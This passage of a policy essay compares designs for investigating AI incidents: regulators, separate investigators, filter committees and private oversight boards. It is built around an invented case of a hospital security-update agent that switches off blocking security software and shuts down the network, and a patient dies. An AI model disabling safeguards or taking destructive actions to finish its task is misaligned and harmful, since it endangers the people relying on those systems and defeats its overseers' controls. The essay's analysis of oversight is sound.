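The Joint Committee on Human Rights instead wants a single body to monitor harms, set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. One body would be easier for the public to find and complain to. But if one of its own codes had contributed to an accident, the body would have a reason to play down the code's role.

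A proposal for Utah has a similar weakness. The Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, wants the state's AI office to investigate incidents jointly with developers and outside experts, emphasising prevention over enforcement. Companies that test products under the office's supervision would pledge to publish the findings, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. But the office runs a programme that exempts AI companies from some rules, so it could be investigating an incident that one of its own exemptions made possible.

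*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) describes a private alternative. Yoshino and Lemos, who sit on the board that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, want AI companies to set up similar bodies. A company could not take back the funding it gave such a body. Members would serve fixed terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. These bodies would publish their decisions with reasons, and some of the decisions would be binding.

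Irrevocable funding would remove much of the pressure that Saurous described. But Meta has to follow its Oversight Board's decisions only on whether to leave a post up or take it down. It can reject the board's broader recommendations, though by the board's count it has adopted about 75% of more than 300, wholly or in part. The remedies for an AI incident, such as changing a training method, are more like those recommendations than a decision about one post. A private body also couldn't require a victim to hand over records.

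The proposals also differ on what companies should get in return for reporting. GovAI proposes a safe harbour, while Australia's committee prefers to limit how regulators use the reports. Under the committee's plan, regulators could not base a penalty on what a company was required to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could investigate independently and impose a penalty based on other evidence. This offers less than a safe harbour to a company that might otherwise stay silent, but a reckless company could still be fined.

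### A hospital loses its network

An invented example shows how much the choice of design matters. A hospital rents an AI agent to install security updates. At 1 a.m. on a Sunday, the hospital's security software blocks an update, so the agent shuts down the network it runs on. Doctors can't see patient records for nine hours, and a patient dies after receiving a drug listed among the allergies in her records.

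Two weeks earlier, an engineer at the AI company had told her manager that the agent sometimes switched off security tools that got in its way. The manager released the agent anyway. They spoke in a corridor, and neither wrote anything down. Another 400 hospitals use the same agent.

Suppose the country has a 24-hour reporting deadline like Ortega's, and its AI regulator can order an emergency shutdown. California's expert panel recommended giving the state this shutdown power, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

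The first hours would be similar under all three designs. Hospital staff would disconnect the agent, call the company and call an emergency line. A single number for all such reports would help. The US National Response Center has one for environmental damage and railway accidents, and it passes the reports to the right agencies.

The company then has to decide whether to suspend the agent everywhere. If it refuses, the regulator can order the suspension. A complete shutdown might leave some of the other hospitals open to attack, so the regulator might let the agent look for security problems but forbid it to change anything.

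Investigators also have to preserve evidence before anyone makes repairs. The company wants to correct the agent by Monday, and the hospital wants to wipe and restart its machines. Investigators need to save the exact version of the model, its instructions and surrounding software, both sets of logs, and copies of the affected machines. The designs differ more after this step.

| | Separate investigator | Filter committee | Advisory panel |
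|---|---|---|---|
| Who is told? | The regulator and the investigator | The committee, and the regulator because of the emergency | The regulator, which tells the panel |
| Who can order a stop? | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator, with the panel's advice |
| Who preserves the model and logs? | The investigator | The company, as a condition of clearance | The company, on the regulator's orders |
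| Who interviews staff? | The investigator, in confidence | The committee | The regulator, with help from the panel |
| What may prosecutors obtain? | The company's own records; interviews only with a court order | The committee's file, after an adverse finding | Whatever the regulator has, unless the law limits sharing |
| When is referral required? | On signs of intentional harm, destroyed evidence or lies to the investigator | Whenever the company failed a standard of care | The regulator already has the case, but must refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
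| When does the public get an explanation? | Probably after a year or more | Perhaps never, if the committee clears the company | When the regulator closes its case |
| Who checks the fixes? | The regulator; the investigator publishes the replies to its advice | The regulator, but only after an adverse finding | The regulator |

The filter committee is poorly suited to harms that could quickly be repeated. An agent that has just shut down one hospital could shut down another, so the regulator has to know at once, and the company would lose most of the privacy that was supposed to encourage it to report. A filter makes more sense for near misses that are already over, which are also the most numerous incidents.

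The other two designs differ most in how they treat the corridor conversation. The engineer can describe it to a separate investigator in confidence, and the investigator can state in the public final report that a manager knew about the fault. Prosecutors can read the report and question the engineer and the manager themselves, but they need a court order to get the record of the interview. They may never be able to prove what the manager knew, because nobody wrote anything down at the time.

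If the regulator questions the engineer, with a panel advising it, her lawyer will probably tell her to say very little. If she talks anyway, the regulator may have enough evidence for a fine. If she doesn't, it may conclude that nobody at the company had noticed the fault and order more testing, when the company had found the fault and a manager there had ignored it.

A legislature would have to choose the referral rule for the separate investigator. It could require fewer referrals than the table does, as in English health care, or more. Under the table's rule, the investigator would not refer the manager, who was reckless at worst, and the patient's family would find that hard to accept. Requiring referral for recklessness would satisfy them, but it would also give any manager who had ignored a warning a strong reason to keep quiet about it.

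A month later, investigators run the agent in a copy of the hospital's network. The agent shuts the network down in 6% of runs when security software blocks an update, and in none when the update isn't blocked. The investigators still have to find out whether it mistakes the software for a fault or is deliberately trying to remove it. Investigators under any of the designs could run this test if the law gave them access to the model. A separate investigator could publish the result immediately so that other developers could test their own agents, while a regulator preparing a penalty might withhold it until the case was over.

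The regulator would have the advantage once the cause was clear. It could order the company to retrain the agent and, if it had the powers Ortega proposes, make every developer of similar agents run the same test. A separate investigator could only recommend these steps, and the regulator could reject the recommendations.

Suppose, though, that the regulator had reviewed the agent in the spring and accepted the company's claim that the agent could not override security software. A separate investigator could list that decision among the causes, as the US transport board did with the aviation regulator after the Boeing panel blew out. An advisory panel could tell the regulator the same thing, but the regulator would decide whether to disclose it. A filter committee would have no reason to raise the matter, because its task is to judge the company.

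Someone also has to check that the repair works and keeps working, since the next version of the agent may bring the fault back. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators who stay inside a company could follow a repair to completion and keep testing it as the company's systems change. US nuclear plants already have at least two resident inspectors each. Evaluators who share an office with the company's engineers for years may become less willing to criticise them, so Charnock and colleagues suggest having fellow evaluators from outside the company review their findings.

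Resident evaluators could work alongside any of the three designs. In the hospital case, they might have heard about the engineer's warning before the agent went on sale. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to the company's board and, if the company does nothing, to the government.
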